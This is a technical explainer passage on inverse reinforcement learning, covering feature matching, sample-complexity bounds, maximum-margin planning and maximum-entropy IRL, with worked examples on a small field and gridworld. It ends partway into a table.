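They compared the algorithms in a small driving simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. The projection method matched that rate exactly, while the game-theoretic policy drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. No policy can beat this expert on speed, so v* is 0 and the drop in collisions is more than the theory guarantees. A second expert drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. The projection method copied this expert too, but the game-theoretic policy drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. The game-theoretic algorithm produced the same behavior with no expert,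 in which case it sets μ_E to zero and finds the best policy for the worst allowed weights.

The improvement therefore comes from the designer's knowledge of the signs, and the bad expert's demonstrations made no visible contribution. If the designer isn't sure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to 0, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert.

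### Many policies have the same totals

Ratliff and colleagues objected in 2009 that feature matching is "simultaneously over-constrained and ill-posed".

It is over-constrained because almost no real expert has the totals of an optimal policy. The planner works in a simplified model of the world, and people rarely act optimally even in the world itself. For example, the expert who steps back on route B has totals of (4, 3), which no direct route or mixture of direct routes can match.

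Abbeel and Ng partly solve the problem of matching the expert's feature expectations by allowing mixtures of optimal policies, whose feature expectations can lie between those of the individual policies. If no mixture matches the expert exactly, the learner can still use the closest one, and its value differs from the expert's by at most the distance between their feature expectations.

However, that distance may be in the features that matter most. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learning agent can't. The post treats the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the human from the agent. Star collection is the easiest way to tell them apart, so the agent is trained to chase stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored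 as high as the human.

The problem is ill-posed because infinitely many mixtures match the expert's feature expectations, and Ratliff and colleagues note that these mixtures can "differ wildly" in behaviour. On the field, any robot that takes A and C equally often has feature expectations of (3, 2), whether it takes B every day, never, or on one day in three.

If the true reward depends only on road and grass, all these robots are equally good, and a learner has no reason to prefer the one that behaves most like the expert. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, accept that the learned policy can be very different from the expert's. That is reasonable as long as the features are complete. If the expert takes B for its shade and shade isn't a feature, the robot that tosses a coin between A and C misses the shade.

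Syed and colleagues also showed how to replace the mixed policy, which starts with a coin toss, with a single policy that depends only on the current state. In each state, the new policy chooses actions in proportion to how often the mixed policy takes them there. It has the same visitation frequencies as the mixed policy, so its value is the same too. Their linear program finds such a policy directly, and it ran up to two orders of magnitude faster than the game-theoretic algorithm. But converting the policy doesn't remove the ambiguity. The robot's only choice on the field is at the start, so the converted policy still takes A half the time and C half the time.

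Policies with equal averages can also differ on individual trips. With w = (−1, −2), the expert on route B scores −7 every time, while the coin-tossing robot scores −6 or −8. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) tries to match the whole distribution of the expert's scores instead of just the average. In one variant, the reward is linear in known features with unknown weights, and the learner matches the distribution of the feature totals. On the field, the learner must then take route B, because the expert's feature totals are always (3, 2) and only B produces them. However, the set of policies this method has to consider may be too large.

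In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues kept the matching condition and used the principle of maximum entropy to choose one distribution over routes from all those that satisfy it.

### Matching without designer-chosen features

Some recent algorithms keep Abbeel and Ng's procedure almost unchanged. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) adapts its max-margin version for a quantum computer and lets the planner return policies that are only nearly optimal.

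Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) use successor features in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*. These are feature expectations counted from a particular state and action onwards, and a neural network can learn to predict them from experience. As in the projection method, the algorithm sets the weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. But it adjusts a single policy a little at a time to reduce this difference, without solving a complete planning problem for each set of weights or keeping a mixture of old policies.

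The algorithm also learns the features while it trains the policy, for example by training a network to predict the next state, rather than using ones a designer chose. The bound on value still requires the expert's reward to be linear in these features, and Jain and colleagues can only conjecture that learned features are rich enough for this.

They tested the method on 10 simulated control tasks, using one demonstration per task from a trained agent and no record of that agent's actions. It scored 16% higher on average than the competing methods. Features from a network that predicts the next state worked best overall, while those from a random, untrained network did well on the four-legged robot but poorly on the walker and cheetah tasks.

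## How many demonstrations does a linear reward need?

The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations μ_E by recording m trajectories, adding up the discounted features along each one, and averaging. Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 2 gives a number of trajectories that is always enough. Let ε be the loss in value that the designer will accept, and δ the acceptable probability of failure. With the same limits on the features and weights as before, it suffices to have

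m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

independent trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then stops within the number of iterations in Theorem 1, and its policy earns at most ε less than the expert's.

This formula does not depend on the number of states, so a field with a million cells needs no more demonstrations than one with 15, as long as the designer describes both with the same few features.

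The required number of trajectories can still be large. With 10 features and γ = 0.9, values run up to 10. For an accepted loss of ε = 1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the first factor is 2,000 and the logarithm is about 6, which gives roughly 12,000 trajectories. The trajectories can be short, because the steps after the 44th add less than 0.1 to any feature's total.

### The proof

The proof has four steps.

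1. Multiply each feature's discounted total by 1−γ, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, says that the average of m such totals misses the true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2·exp(−2τ²m).
2. The probability that at least one of the k features misses by more than τ is at most k times as large, or 2k·exp(−2τ²m). Statisticians call this a union bound.
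3. If every unscaled total is within ε/(2√k) of the truth, the distance between the estimate and μ_E is at most √k times that, or ε/2. So set τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k), set the probability from step 2 equal to δ, and solve for m.
4. Run the algorithm until its policy is within ε/2 of the estimate. The policy is then within ε of μ_E, and the earlier bound on value applies.

The learner needs repeated demonstrations only if the robot's behavior is random. If the robot on the field always takes route B, one trip gives its totals exactly. If it picks route A or route C at random each day, the learner has to estimate the share of A trips, and an error of one twelfth in that share changes the estimated road total by half a cell. By Hoeffding's inequality, 266 trips are enough for a 95% chance of being at least that close. If the two routes are equally likely, about 140 trips are enough.

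### Where the factor k comes from

Step 3 is the wasteful one. It makes every feature accurate to ε/(2√k), to guard against a weight vector of length 1 that combines all the errors in the worst possible way. But Theorem 2 already assumes something stricter about the weights, which is that their absolute values add up to at most 1. Under that assumption, the error in the value is a weighted average of the errors in the features (or less), so

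|w·(estimate − μ_E)| ≤ the largest error in any single feature

An accuracy of ε/2 on each feature is therefore enough. The √k disappears from τ, and the requirement falls to

m ≥ 2 / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The remaining k comes from the union bound, since more features mean more chances for one of them to be badly off.

Syed and Schapire published a bound of this kind for their game-theoretic algorithm. Their proof divides the allowed error differently, replacing ε with at most ε/3, which makes the constant nine times larger. The table compares the three bounds at the values of γ, ε and δ from the first example.

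| Features | Theorem 2 | Each feature separately | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 900 | 7,900 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 10,800 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 million | 2,100 | 19,000 |

Theorem 2 gives the better of the two published bounds when there are fewer than nine features, but a much worse one when there are 1,000. Syed and Schapire didn't claim their better bound for many features as an advantage of their algorithm because, after corresponding with Abbeel, they believed the same analysis would work for the projection method.

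The logarithmic bound doesn't automatically carry over to the projection method. Noise can produce an estimate that no policy's feature totals match. The expert's own totals are still within ε/2 of the estimate on every feature, so a learner that minimizes the largest gap will find a policy at least as close. The projection method minimizes Euclidean distance instead, and the nearest point by that measure could have a larger gap on one feature. I expect this to matter little in practice.

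Ziebart and colleagues make the same argument for their maximum-entropy method, and add in a footnote that margin-based methods use techniques that scale linearly in the number of features. But the logarithm comes from how accurately m trajectories estimate the expert's totals, not from entropy, and every method that matches those totals can use the same estimate.

### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on their 128 by 128 grid with 64 block features. Each block had a 10% chance of a non-zero reward, so a typical grid had six or seven rewarding blocks. The expert followed an optimal policy from a random starting cell. When the learner knew μ_E exactly, the max-margin and projection versions approached it at similar speeds over 30 iterations, with the projection version slightly ahead on average over 40 runs.

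Then they estimated μ_E from samples, varying the number of trajectories from 1 to 100,000 and averaging over 20 random grids. They compared their algorithm with three ways of copying the expert's actions:

- The first copies the expert's action in any cell where the expert has been, and moves at random in all the others.
- The second works out how often the expert chose each action within a block, and picks actions in those proportions everywhere in the block.
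- The third always takes the expert's most common action in the block.

Abbeel and Ng report that their algorithm needed "only a few" trajectories to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copy the expert's actions directly. One of those methods must learn what to do in each of 16,384 cells separately. The methods that learn one rule per block of cells do better at first, but they never reach the expert's level because a single rule can't represent a route that turns in the middle of a block.

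This is decent evidence that a simple reward can be easier to learn than the policy it produces. But the test favored the algorithm, because the true reward was exactly linear in the 64 features and each run's score was the value of the best policy on the algorithm's list, which only someone who knows the true reward can identify.

The gap between theory and experiment is enormous. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and an ε of 10, Theorem 2 gives about 100,000 trajectories. Part of the gap comes from treating the features as if they could all be large at once. On this grid exactly one block feature is on at any time, so the 64 discounted totals of a trajectory add up to 100, and the vector of totals can't be longer than 100. The average of m independent vectors of length at most L has a mean squared distance from the truth of at most L²/m. With 400 trajectories, that makes the typical error at most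 5, which is the ε/2 that the proof needs. (The theorem wants this accuracy with 95% probability, so the true requirement is somewhat higher.)

The rest of the gap is probably because the guarantee covers every possible weight vector. When an expert heads for the best nearby block and stays there, a few trips show a lot about its preferences, and the planner only needs weights that send it to the right place.

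Abbeel and Ng also ran a version that was given the blocks with non-zero rewards, but not the size of those rewards, and it learned from fewer trajectories. With six relevant features instead of 64, the Theorem 2 bound drops from 100,000 trajectories to about 6,600, while the feature-by-feature bound drops only from about 1,600 to 1,100. Knowing which features matter can therefore replace some of the demonstrations.

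### Robots

The driving styles from the previous section each came from a single two-minute trajectory. For 15 features, with the same γ, ε and δ as on the grid, Theorem 2 gives about 19,000 trajectories.

Other early uses also needed few demonstrations. Slides that Kathy Ge presented on Abbeel and Ng's method describe a four-legged robot from 2008 whose reward had 25 features. A full demonstration would have been a long sequence of footsteps, so Kolter, Abbeel and Ng split the task in two. The robot walked straight across a fairly simple board, and the teacher marked the best path for the body and the best foothold near each step, with about 20 foothold labels in all. With the learned weights, the robot planned its way over terrain it had not trained on.

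Twenty labels may be enough for 25 weights because each label marks one spot as better than every other spot in a small area, which puts many constraints on the weights. The theorem doesn't account for this because it counts whole trajectories.

For parking, the car's reward traded off curvature, smoothness, distance to obstacles and alignment with the main directions of the car park. The teacher drove in one car park, and the car planned with the learned weights in another. Different demonstrations produced a "nice" style, a "sloppy" one and one that allowed reversing. The same slides cover autonomous helicopter flight, including flips and funnels, learned from a teacher's flight.

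None of this tests the bound either, but it shows that a few demonstrations could produce useful behaviour on real machines when engineers had chosen the features well.

### What the count leaves out

Theorem 2 bounds the number of demonstrations needed from the expert but not the planner's computation, which on the grid meant running value iteration over every cell in each iteration of the algorithm.

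The theorem also leaves out the designer's work, because it assumes that somebody has already written down k features whose weighted sum can equal the true reward. If engineers spend a month choosing 25 good features and then label 20 footholds, the labels are only part of the work of teaching the robot.

The third omission is the most serious for the theory. Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner is given the transition probabilities, and they say that their gridworld learner doesn't estimate them from the demonstrations. Syed and Schapire sketch a method without this assumption, in which the learner estimates the transitions from the expert's trajectories. It uses the estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visits often, and assumes that all other pairs lead to a "dead state". If the expert on the field only takes route A, the learner assumes that routes B and C lead to the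 dead state.

The number of trajectories this needs grows with the cube of the number of states. For the 128 by 128 grid with ε = 10, the expression comes to tens of billions, so Theorem 2 loses its main advantage.

### Exploring instead of watching

Recent theory mostly lets the learner explore the environment for itself. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, need about

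2k·log(2k) / ((1−γ)²ε²)

demonstrations, which is nearly the 2004 formula, although their learner starts without knowing the dynamics. The cost has moved to the exploration. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their learner takes k³/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) steps in the environment. In the example with 10 features, that is 100 billion steps.

*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) reduces this to roughly 300 million steps for the same example. It also removes k from the number of expert samples, which becomes W²/((1−γ)²ε²), where W is the maximum length of the weight vector. Each sample is one feature vector from a random moment of the expert's behaviour, so it contains much less than a trajectory. The number of samples can still depend on k through the size of the features, because a vector of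 k features that can all reach 1 may be as long as √k.

According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Moulin and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form on the number of expert samples, so the factors 1/ε² and 1/(1−γ)² in the early bounds were not just an artefact of Hoeffding's inequality. They further showed that a learner that sees the expert's features but not its actions needs at least on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) interactions with the environment, even with unlimited expert data.

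These results depend on a much stronger assumption than a linear reward. In a *linear MDP*, the transition probabilities are also linear in known features:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·m(s′)

where m is unknown. Two state-action pairs with the same features must then lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The road and grass features fail this badly, since two road cells on different routes lead to different places. Moulin and colleagues allow separate features for the reward and for the transitions, which helps, but somebody still has to find features that describe how the world moves. When every action has a fixed outcome, as on the field, that takes about as many features as there are cells to move to.

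Copying the expert can also need fewer demonstrations than the early experiments suggest. Viano and colleagues list a bound for plain copying that grows as |S|/ε, where |S| is the number of states, while the bound for their own method grows as k/ε². Both bounds depend on the length of the task in the same way. With 15 cells, two features and ε = 0.1, that is 150 for copying against 200 for their method (again without constants and logarithms). On the large grid, the bound for feature matching is much smaller than the one for copying.

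A learner that can neither explore nor consult a model of the dynamics can need many demonstrations even when the reward is simple. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves this with many copies of a small problem. In each copy, one of two actions leads through a state that the expert avoids, and that action varies from copy to copy. Although the reward has only two possible weight vectors, the number of demonstrations has to grow linearly with the number of states, because seeing the expert's choice in one copy doesn't help the learner choose in another. Abbeel and Ng's learner would avoid this problem because it would know where each action leads.

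### Learning the reward takes more than learning the policy

These bounds concern how well the learner behaves, but recovering the rewards is harder. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that an algorithm that estimates the whole feasible set of rewards needs a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states, even in a linear MDP and even if it can ask the expert what it would do in any state. Roughly, the expert's choice in each state can rule out more rewards, so skipping a state can leave the estimated set too large. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extends the result to experts that are not quite optimal.

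Lazzati and colleagues get around this by asking an easier question, which is how large the gap is between the expert's score and the optimal score under a given candidate reward. Suppose the expert on the field takes route A. Under w = (−1, −2), A is the best route, so the gap is 0. Under w = (−1, −1), A scores −6 and C scores −4, so the gap is 2. The learner accepts a reward if the gap is below a chosen threshold.

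For linear rewards, the expert's half of this calculation is w times the estimated feature totals, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with k, not with the number of states, as in the 2004 result. The other half is the value of the best policy, which the learner has to find by exploring. If the transition probabilities have no special structure and the algorithm must be able to judge any reward, the exploration needed grows with the square of the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. They ran no experiments, and they describe the assumptions of a linear MDP as too strong for many real applications.

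## How does maximum-margin planning learn a cost function?

Abbeel and Ng judged a learner by the reward it earns under the expert's weights, which nobody can observe. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff and colleagues instead measured how far the learner's path strays from the expert's. Their learner looks for costs that make an ordinary planner reproduce the demonstrated paths on all the training maps at once.

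Maximum-margin planning doesn't require the expert to maximize any reward. The expert may just have drawn a sensible-looking line on a satellite photograph. The costs are only a way to make the planner produce the desired paths, so two very different sets of costs are equally good if they lead to the same paths.

### Building the objective

Cost is negative reward, so the cost weights are c = −w. The cost of a cell s is c·φ(s), and the cost of a path p is c·μ(p), where μ(p) is the sum of φ(s) over the cells on the path.

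The designer also supplies a *loss* L(p), which measures how bad it is to take path p instead of the expert's. The simplest loss counts the cells of p that the expert's path doesn't visit. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results from a smoothed version that assigns a smaller loss to cells close to the expert's path. The method accepts any loss that is a sum over the cells of p.

The learner wants the demonstrated path to be cheaper than every other path, by a margin equal to the other path's loss:

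c·μ_demo ≤ c·μ(p) − L(p)  for every path p

A path must cost at least 1 more than the demonstration for each cell it strays, so a path that strays by forty cells must cost at least 40 more.

As in Ng and Russell's linear program, larger weights would widen every gap, so the learner looks for the smallest c that meets the constraints. Such a c may not exist, so each map also gets a slack variable ζ, the amount by which its constraints can fail, and the objective includes a penalty on ζ.

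A large map has too many paths to check one by one, but if the constraint holds for the path with the smallest right-hand side, it holds for all of them. To find that path, the learner subtracts the loss from the cost map, cell by cell, and runs the planner on the result. This is called *loss-augmented planning*. The subtraction lowers the cost of the wrong cells, which Ratliff and colleagues compared in 2009 to a handicap during training. If the demonstrated path still has the lowest cost, it will have the lowest cost by a margin on the original map.

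At the best solution, each slack variable equals the shortfall on its map, so the learner can put the shortfall straight into the objective:

R(c) = average over maps of { c·μ_demo − min over p of [ c·μ(p) − L(p) ] } + (λ/2)‖c‖²

The term in braces is never negative, because the demonstrated path is one of the paths p and has a loss of 0. The term is a version of the hinge loss from support vector machines, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The whole function is convex in c.

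The term in braces is also at least as large as the loss L(p) of the path p that the robot would take. The robot takes the lowest-cost path on the real cost map, so the demonstration's cost minus the cost of p is at least 0, and adding the loss gives at least L(p). Lowering the objective therefore limits how far the robot can stray from the demonstration on the training maps.

### The learning loop

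Ratliff and colleagues also wrote the problem as a single quadratic program, but it has constraints for every state-action pair on every map. Solving it is at least as hard as solving one planning problem by linear programming, which is much slower than A*. They used the subgradient method instead, a version of gradient descent for convex functions with kinks. The slope of the objective is

g = average over maps of { μ_demo − μ(p*) } + λc

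where p* is the path that the loss-augmented planner returned. If p* crosses more grass than the demonstration does, the grass entry of the difference is negative, and a step against g raises the cost of grass. The full loop is:

1. Start with all weights at 0.
2. On each map, compute the cost of every cell and subtract its loss.
3. Run the planner on the result to get p*.
4. Add up the features along the demonstration and along p*, and compute g.
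5. Replace c with c − αg, where α is a step size fixed in advance.
6. If the new weights break a constraint, such as a minimum cost for each cell, move them back to weights that satisfy it, then return to step 2.

This loop treats the planner as a black box, so a robot can train with the planner it already uses. If actions can fail, policies replace paths and feature expectations replace feature totals, but nothing else changes.

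### Training on route A

Suppose the expert on the field takes route A, and each cell off the route has a loss of 1. Route B then has a loss of 5 and route C a loss of 4. The margins require

6·road ≤ 3·road + 2·grass − 5
6·road ≤ 4·grass − 4

where "road" and "grass" are the costs of one cell. The constraint from B is the harder one to meet, and it says that 2·grass − 3·road must be at least 5. The smallest weights that satisfy it are −1.15 for road and 0.77 for grass, but A* can't work with negative costs. The smallest non-negative costs are 0 for road and 2.5 for grass. A then costs 0, B costs 5 and C costs 10.

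The loop gets close to this in a few steps. The table uses a step size of 0.5, leaves out the penalty on weights, and resets any negative cost to 0.

| Costs (road, grass) | A | B minus loss | C minus loss | Planner returns | New costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −5 | −4 | B | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −3 | 0 | B | (0, 2) |
| (0, 2) | 0 | −1 | 4 | B | (0, 3) |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 1 | 8 | A | stop |

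An ordinary planner would already choose A in the second row, where B costs 2 and C costs 4. Without the loss, the learner would have stopped there, but the loss keeps it going until the gap is wide enough. The steps are too large to land on 2.5, but the loop would settle there with shrinking steps and a small penalty on the weights.

### Why costs need a floor

If the learned road cost were 0, the planner would accept a detour of a thousand road cells to avoid one cell of grass. A* also needs every cost to be strictly positive. Ratliff and colleagues therefore require every cell to cost at least some positive constant. With a loss of 1 per cell, that constant should be more than 1, because otherwise the loss-augmented map can contain cells with negative costs.

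With a floor of 2, the smallest costs that meet the margins are 2 for road and 5.5 for grass. With a floor of 3, they are 3 and 7. Both pairs reproduce route A with the full margin, but they lead to different routes in the second field, where the robot chooses between 10 road cells and 4 grass cells. With the first pair, the road route costs 20 and the grass route 22, so the robot stays on the road. With the second, the road route costs 30 and the grass route 28, so it drives over the grass. Both choices are consistent with the demonstration, so the robot's route depends on the floor, which the designer added to keep A* working.

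Ratliff and colleagues suggest another way to add prior knowledge, by penalizing the distance from an engineer's existing costs instead of from zero. If the engineer's guess is 1 for road and 2 for grass, the closest costs that meet the margins are 0.08 and 2.62. The road cost stays barely positive without a floor.

The developers of maximum-margin planning acknowledged in 2009 that penalizing large weights has a side effect. A feature with values ten times larger than another's needs a much smaller weight to have the same effect on the cost map, so it tends to dominate the map. The learned costs therefore depend partly on the units the designer chose.

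### Training on route B

No reward over road and grass makes B strictly best, so no weights can meet the margins when the expert takes B. Route A now has a loss of 6 and C a loss of 4, and the slack has to satisfy

ζ ≥ 6 − (3·road − 2·grass)
ζ ≥ 4 + (3·road − 2·grass)

Adding the two lines gives 2ζ ≥ 10, so the slack is at least 5 whatever the costs are. It equals 5 when 3·road − 2·grass is 1, for example with a road cost of 3 and a grass cost of 4. With these costs, A costs 18, B costs 17 and C costs 16, so the robot takes C every day.

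This answer is sensible by the learner's standard, because C strays from the demonstration by 4 cells and A by 6. The projection method would choose between the two at random.

The shade feature fixes the problem here, as it did for feature matching. Suppose the shaded cell on B is a road cell, and every cell must still cost at least 2. The smallest costs that meet the margins are 7 for road and 10 for grass, with a discount of 5 for shade. B then costs 36, A costs 42 and C costs 40, so A and C exceed B by exactly the 6 and 4 that the losses require.

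### The 2006 experiments

The satellite-image demonstration used this loop with A*. One example path taught the planner to follow roads, and another taught it to hide among trees. Ratliff and colleagues squared the slack and divided it by the length of the demonstrated path so that long paths would not dominate the objective.

The other experiment used laser range readings from a helicopter flown over the area. The features were the means and standard deviations of elevation, reflectance, hue and saturation, measures of local shape, and smoothed copies of all these. The learned paths often matched the expert's on a region held out from training. Where they differed, the learned paths still kept to the roads and avoided buildings and grass.

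They compared the result with two alternatives. One was a classifier that looked at the features around the robot and predicted the expert's next move. It got 70 to 85% of moves right, but the paths it produced were poor. At 85% accuracy, and if the errors were independent, the chance of getting ten moves in a row right would be about 20%. The classifier also has to judge from local features whether a move leads to the goal, which is the planner's job in the other method. (Ratliff and colleagues did add the distance and direction to the goal, and say that good features were hard to find.)

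In the other alternative, a trainer labelled regions by hand as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from those labels. The trainer knew the planner well, revised the labels after watching the results, and had already seen the cost maps from maximum-margin planning. The hand-labelled maps looked right, but the planner did significantly worse with them.

A cost map can rank terrain correctly and still produce the wrong route, because the planner depends on the exact ratios between costs. On the field, if road costs 1 and grass costs 1.4, then A costs 6, B costs 5.8 and C costs 5.6, so the robot takes C and drives over the grass.

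These comparisons support training through the planner, but they come from one data set, and the people who invented the method also built the alternatives. The 2009 paper also reports that the algorithm ran in smaller field tests on a large off-road robot during 2006.

### The regret bound

The loop also works when the maps arrive one at a time. The robot sees a map and plans a path, an expert shows the right path, and the learner takes one step. Ratliff and colleagues bound the total loss that the robot builds up while it learns. Suppose some weights c* would have met every margin on every map. Then, up to a constant factor, the total loss after n maps is at most

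‖c*‖ · √( n(1 + ln n) )

This is 24‖c*‖ for 100 maps and 320‖c*‖ for 10,000 maps, so the total grows about 13-fold when the number of maps grows 100-fold, and the average loss per map goes to zero. A theorem like this is called a regret bound because it compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight.

The formula for the bound doesn't include the number of cells in the map. Ratliff and colleagues say that this depends on the required margin growing with the loss. If every wrong path needed the same margin, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map.

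The theorem's stated conditions have a gap, however. The theorem assumes that each cell's feature vector has length at most 1, but the learner's steps depend on the totals along whole paths. Even on the small field, the difference between A and B is (3, −2), which has length 3.6. The argument seems to need a limit on these totals, and the bound would then be looser for longer paths. The 2006 paper omits the proof for lack of space.

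Perfect weights rarely exist, so Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, add the total slack of the best fixed weights to the bound. If the expert takes route B every day, that adds at least 5 a day, and the bound allows the robot to stray by 5 cells a day forever. They also show that, on a new map drawn from the same source, the expected loss of the averaged weights is at most the average slack during training plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

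### How it differs from feature matching

Ratliff and colleagues likened the difference between feature matching and maximum-margin planning to the difference between generative learning, which models how the data arise, and discriminative learning, which only predicts the output. They wrote that feature matching suits a learner who believes that the expert acts nearly optimally in the decision process and that some policy can nearly match the expert's feature expectations. They called these assumptions strong because a policy that matches the expert does well under every linear cost function at once. Their own method is only meant to mimic the output.

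This is slightly unfair to Abbeel and Ng, whose bound holds even for a bad expert, as long as the learner can match the expert's feature totals. Maximum-margin planning lacks this guarantee. When the expert takes B, tossing a coin between A and C earns the same average reward as the expert under any weights on road and grass. The maximum-margin robot takes C, which can earn less than B. If the expert's true weights are −1 for road and −100 for grass, B scores −203 and C scores −400.

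Copying the demonstrated paths makes sense when the designer has many maps and a planner that must return one definite path. The feature-matching guarantee is more useful if the designer trusts the features and cares about total reward.

### Experts who make mistakes

Ziebart and colleagues, who worked with taxi routes, objected in 2008 that the method works less well when no single reward makes the expert's behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They said this happens often, either because people are imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out something they cared about.

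The slack variables ensure that the program always has a solution, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists them as an advantage because they let the program return a useful reward when the demonstrations are imperfect. But the solution may be a bad one, and a single careless demonstration can spoil what the learner got from a good one.

Suppose the robot trains on route A with a floor of 2, and also on a second map that is all grass, where the expert wanders over 8 cells although 6 would do. No positive cost of grass makes the wandering path cheapest. Its slack grows by 2 for every unit of grass cost, so this example pushes the cost of grass down. While grass costs less than 2.5, the loss-augmented planner on the field returns C, and the slack there falls by 4 for every unit of grass cost, so the field example's upward push is stronger. Above 2.5 the planner returns B, which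 has only 2 grass cells, and the two pushes cancel out. The penalty on the weights then favours the lowest grass cost in that range, so with a small penalty the costs settle at 2 for road and 2.5 for grass. Route A then costs 12 and C costs 10, so the robot no longer follows the road even on the field, where the expert did.

Ratliff and colleagues described this problem themselves in 2009, using a path that stayed too far from some obstacles and so lowered the learned cost of grass. One remedy is to divide each path's counts by its length before comparing them. Both paths on the lawn are then 100% grass, so the difference is zero and the example no longer changes the weights. Another is to compare the planned path with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around the demonstration, rather than with the demonstration itself. This smooths out small mistakes but makes the objective non-convex.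 Both changes lowered the loss on held-out paths, as long as the corridor wasn't too wide.

On the taxi data, the original method's predicted routes shared 75.3% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and Ziebart's maximum-entropy method gave 78.8%.

A much larger comparison had similar results. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) notes that maximum-margin planning scales well, because its inner loop only needs a shortest-path search, but that it "lacks robustness to real-world noise". With a linear reward on a set of metropolitan areas, maximum-margin planning predicted 42.4% of car trips exactly, compared with 42.7% for a hand-designed mix of travel time and penalties and 45.2% for the maximum-entropy method. For two-wheelers, maximum-margin planning beat the hand-designed costs, 46.9% to 44.8%, but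 the maximum-entropy method again did best, at 49.1%.

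## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning choose among rewards?

Maximum-margin planning predicts one path for each trip, but people who make the same trip often choose different ones. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students who drove regularly in their city to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip in each of six situations, such as rush hour and fresh snow. No route got more than 8 votes in any situation.

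Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives every path a probability. It keeps Abbeel and Ng's condition that the learner's feature totals match the expert's. Many distributions over paths meet this condition, so the method chooses the one with the greatest entropy, which determines the reward weights.

### The distribution with the greatest entropy

The entropy of a distribution over paths measures how uncertain it is:

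H = −Σ P(p) ln P(p)

The sum runs over all paths p. Entropy is 0 when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely. The principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes set out in 1957, is to choose the most uncertain distribution that fits the known facts, because any other adds assumptions the facts don't support.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* gives an example of what can go wrong when a model matches feature totals without maximizing entropy. Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match those totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip driving in circles for 136 miles. This distribution has very low entropy. The maximum-entropy distribution spreads the miles and the bridges over many trips.

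Suppose the expert on the field takes route A 80% of the time and route B 20% of the time. The average totals are 5.4 road cells and 0.4 grass cells. Two trips on B have the same totals as one trip on A plus one on C, so the learner can swap them without breaking the match. These are some of the distributions that fit:

| A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.500 |
| 82.6% | 14.7% | 2.6% | 0.536 |
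| 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.518 |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.325 |

The second row has the highest entropy of the distributions that fit. At the maximum, a tiny swap must leave the entropy unchanged, which requires P(B)² = P(A)·P(C). The logarithms of the three probabilities are therefore evenly spaced, like the routes' feature totals.

The general case uses Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to maximize something under constraints. Give each feature a multiplier w_i for the condition that its total matches the expert's, and add one more multiplier η for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(p) to zero gives

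−ln P(p) − 1 + w·μ(p) + η = 0

where μ(p) holds the feature totals of path p. Solving for P(p) gives

P(p) = exp(w·μ(p)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·μ(p)) over all paths. The multipliers turn out to be reward weights, because w·μ(p) is the total reward of path p under a linear reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times more likely. This is McFadden's conditional logit model with whole paths as the options.

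If the expert always takes B, the feature totals are (3, 2), and the highest-entropy distribution that matches them gives each route a probability of one third. Any weights that are a multiple of (2, 3), including zero, produce this distribution.

### Fitting the weights

The formula gives a probability for every recorded trip, so the learner can look for the weights that make the recorded trips most likely. The average log-probability of the trips is

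L(w) = w·μ_E − ln Z(w)

Its slope is the expert's feature totals minus the learner's:

∇L = μ_E − Σ P(p) μ(p)

If the expert crosses more road than the learner does, the learner raises the weight on road. When the slope reaches zero the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee on value carries over. L has a single peak, so climbing it can't get stuck lower down. Here is the climb for the 80/20 expert, starting from zero weights with a step size of 0.1:

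| Weights (road, grass) | A | B | C | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
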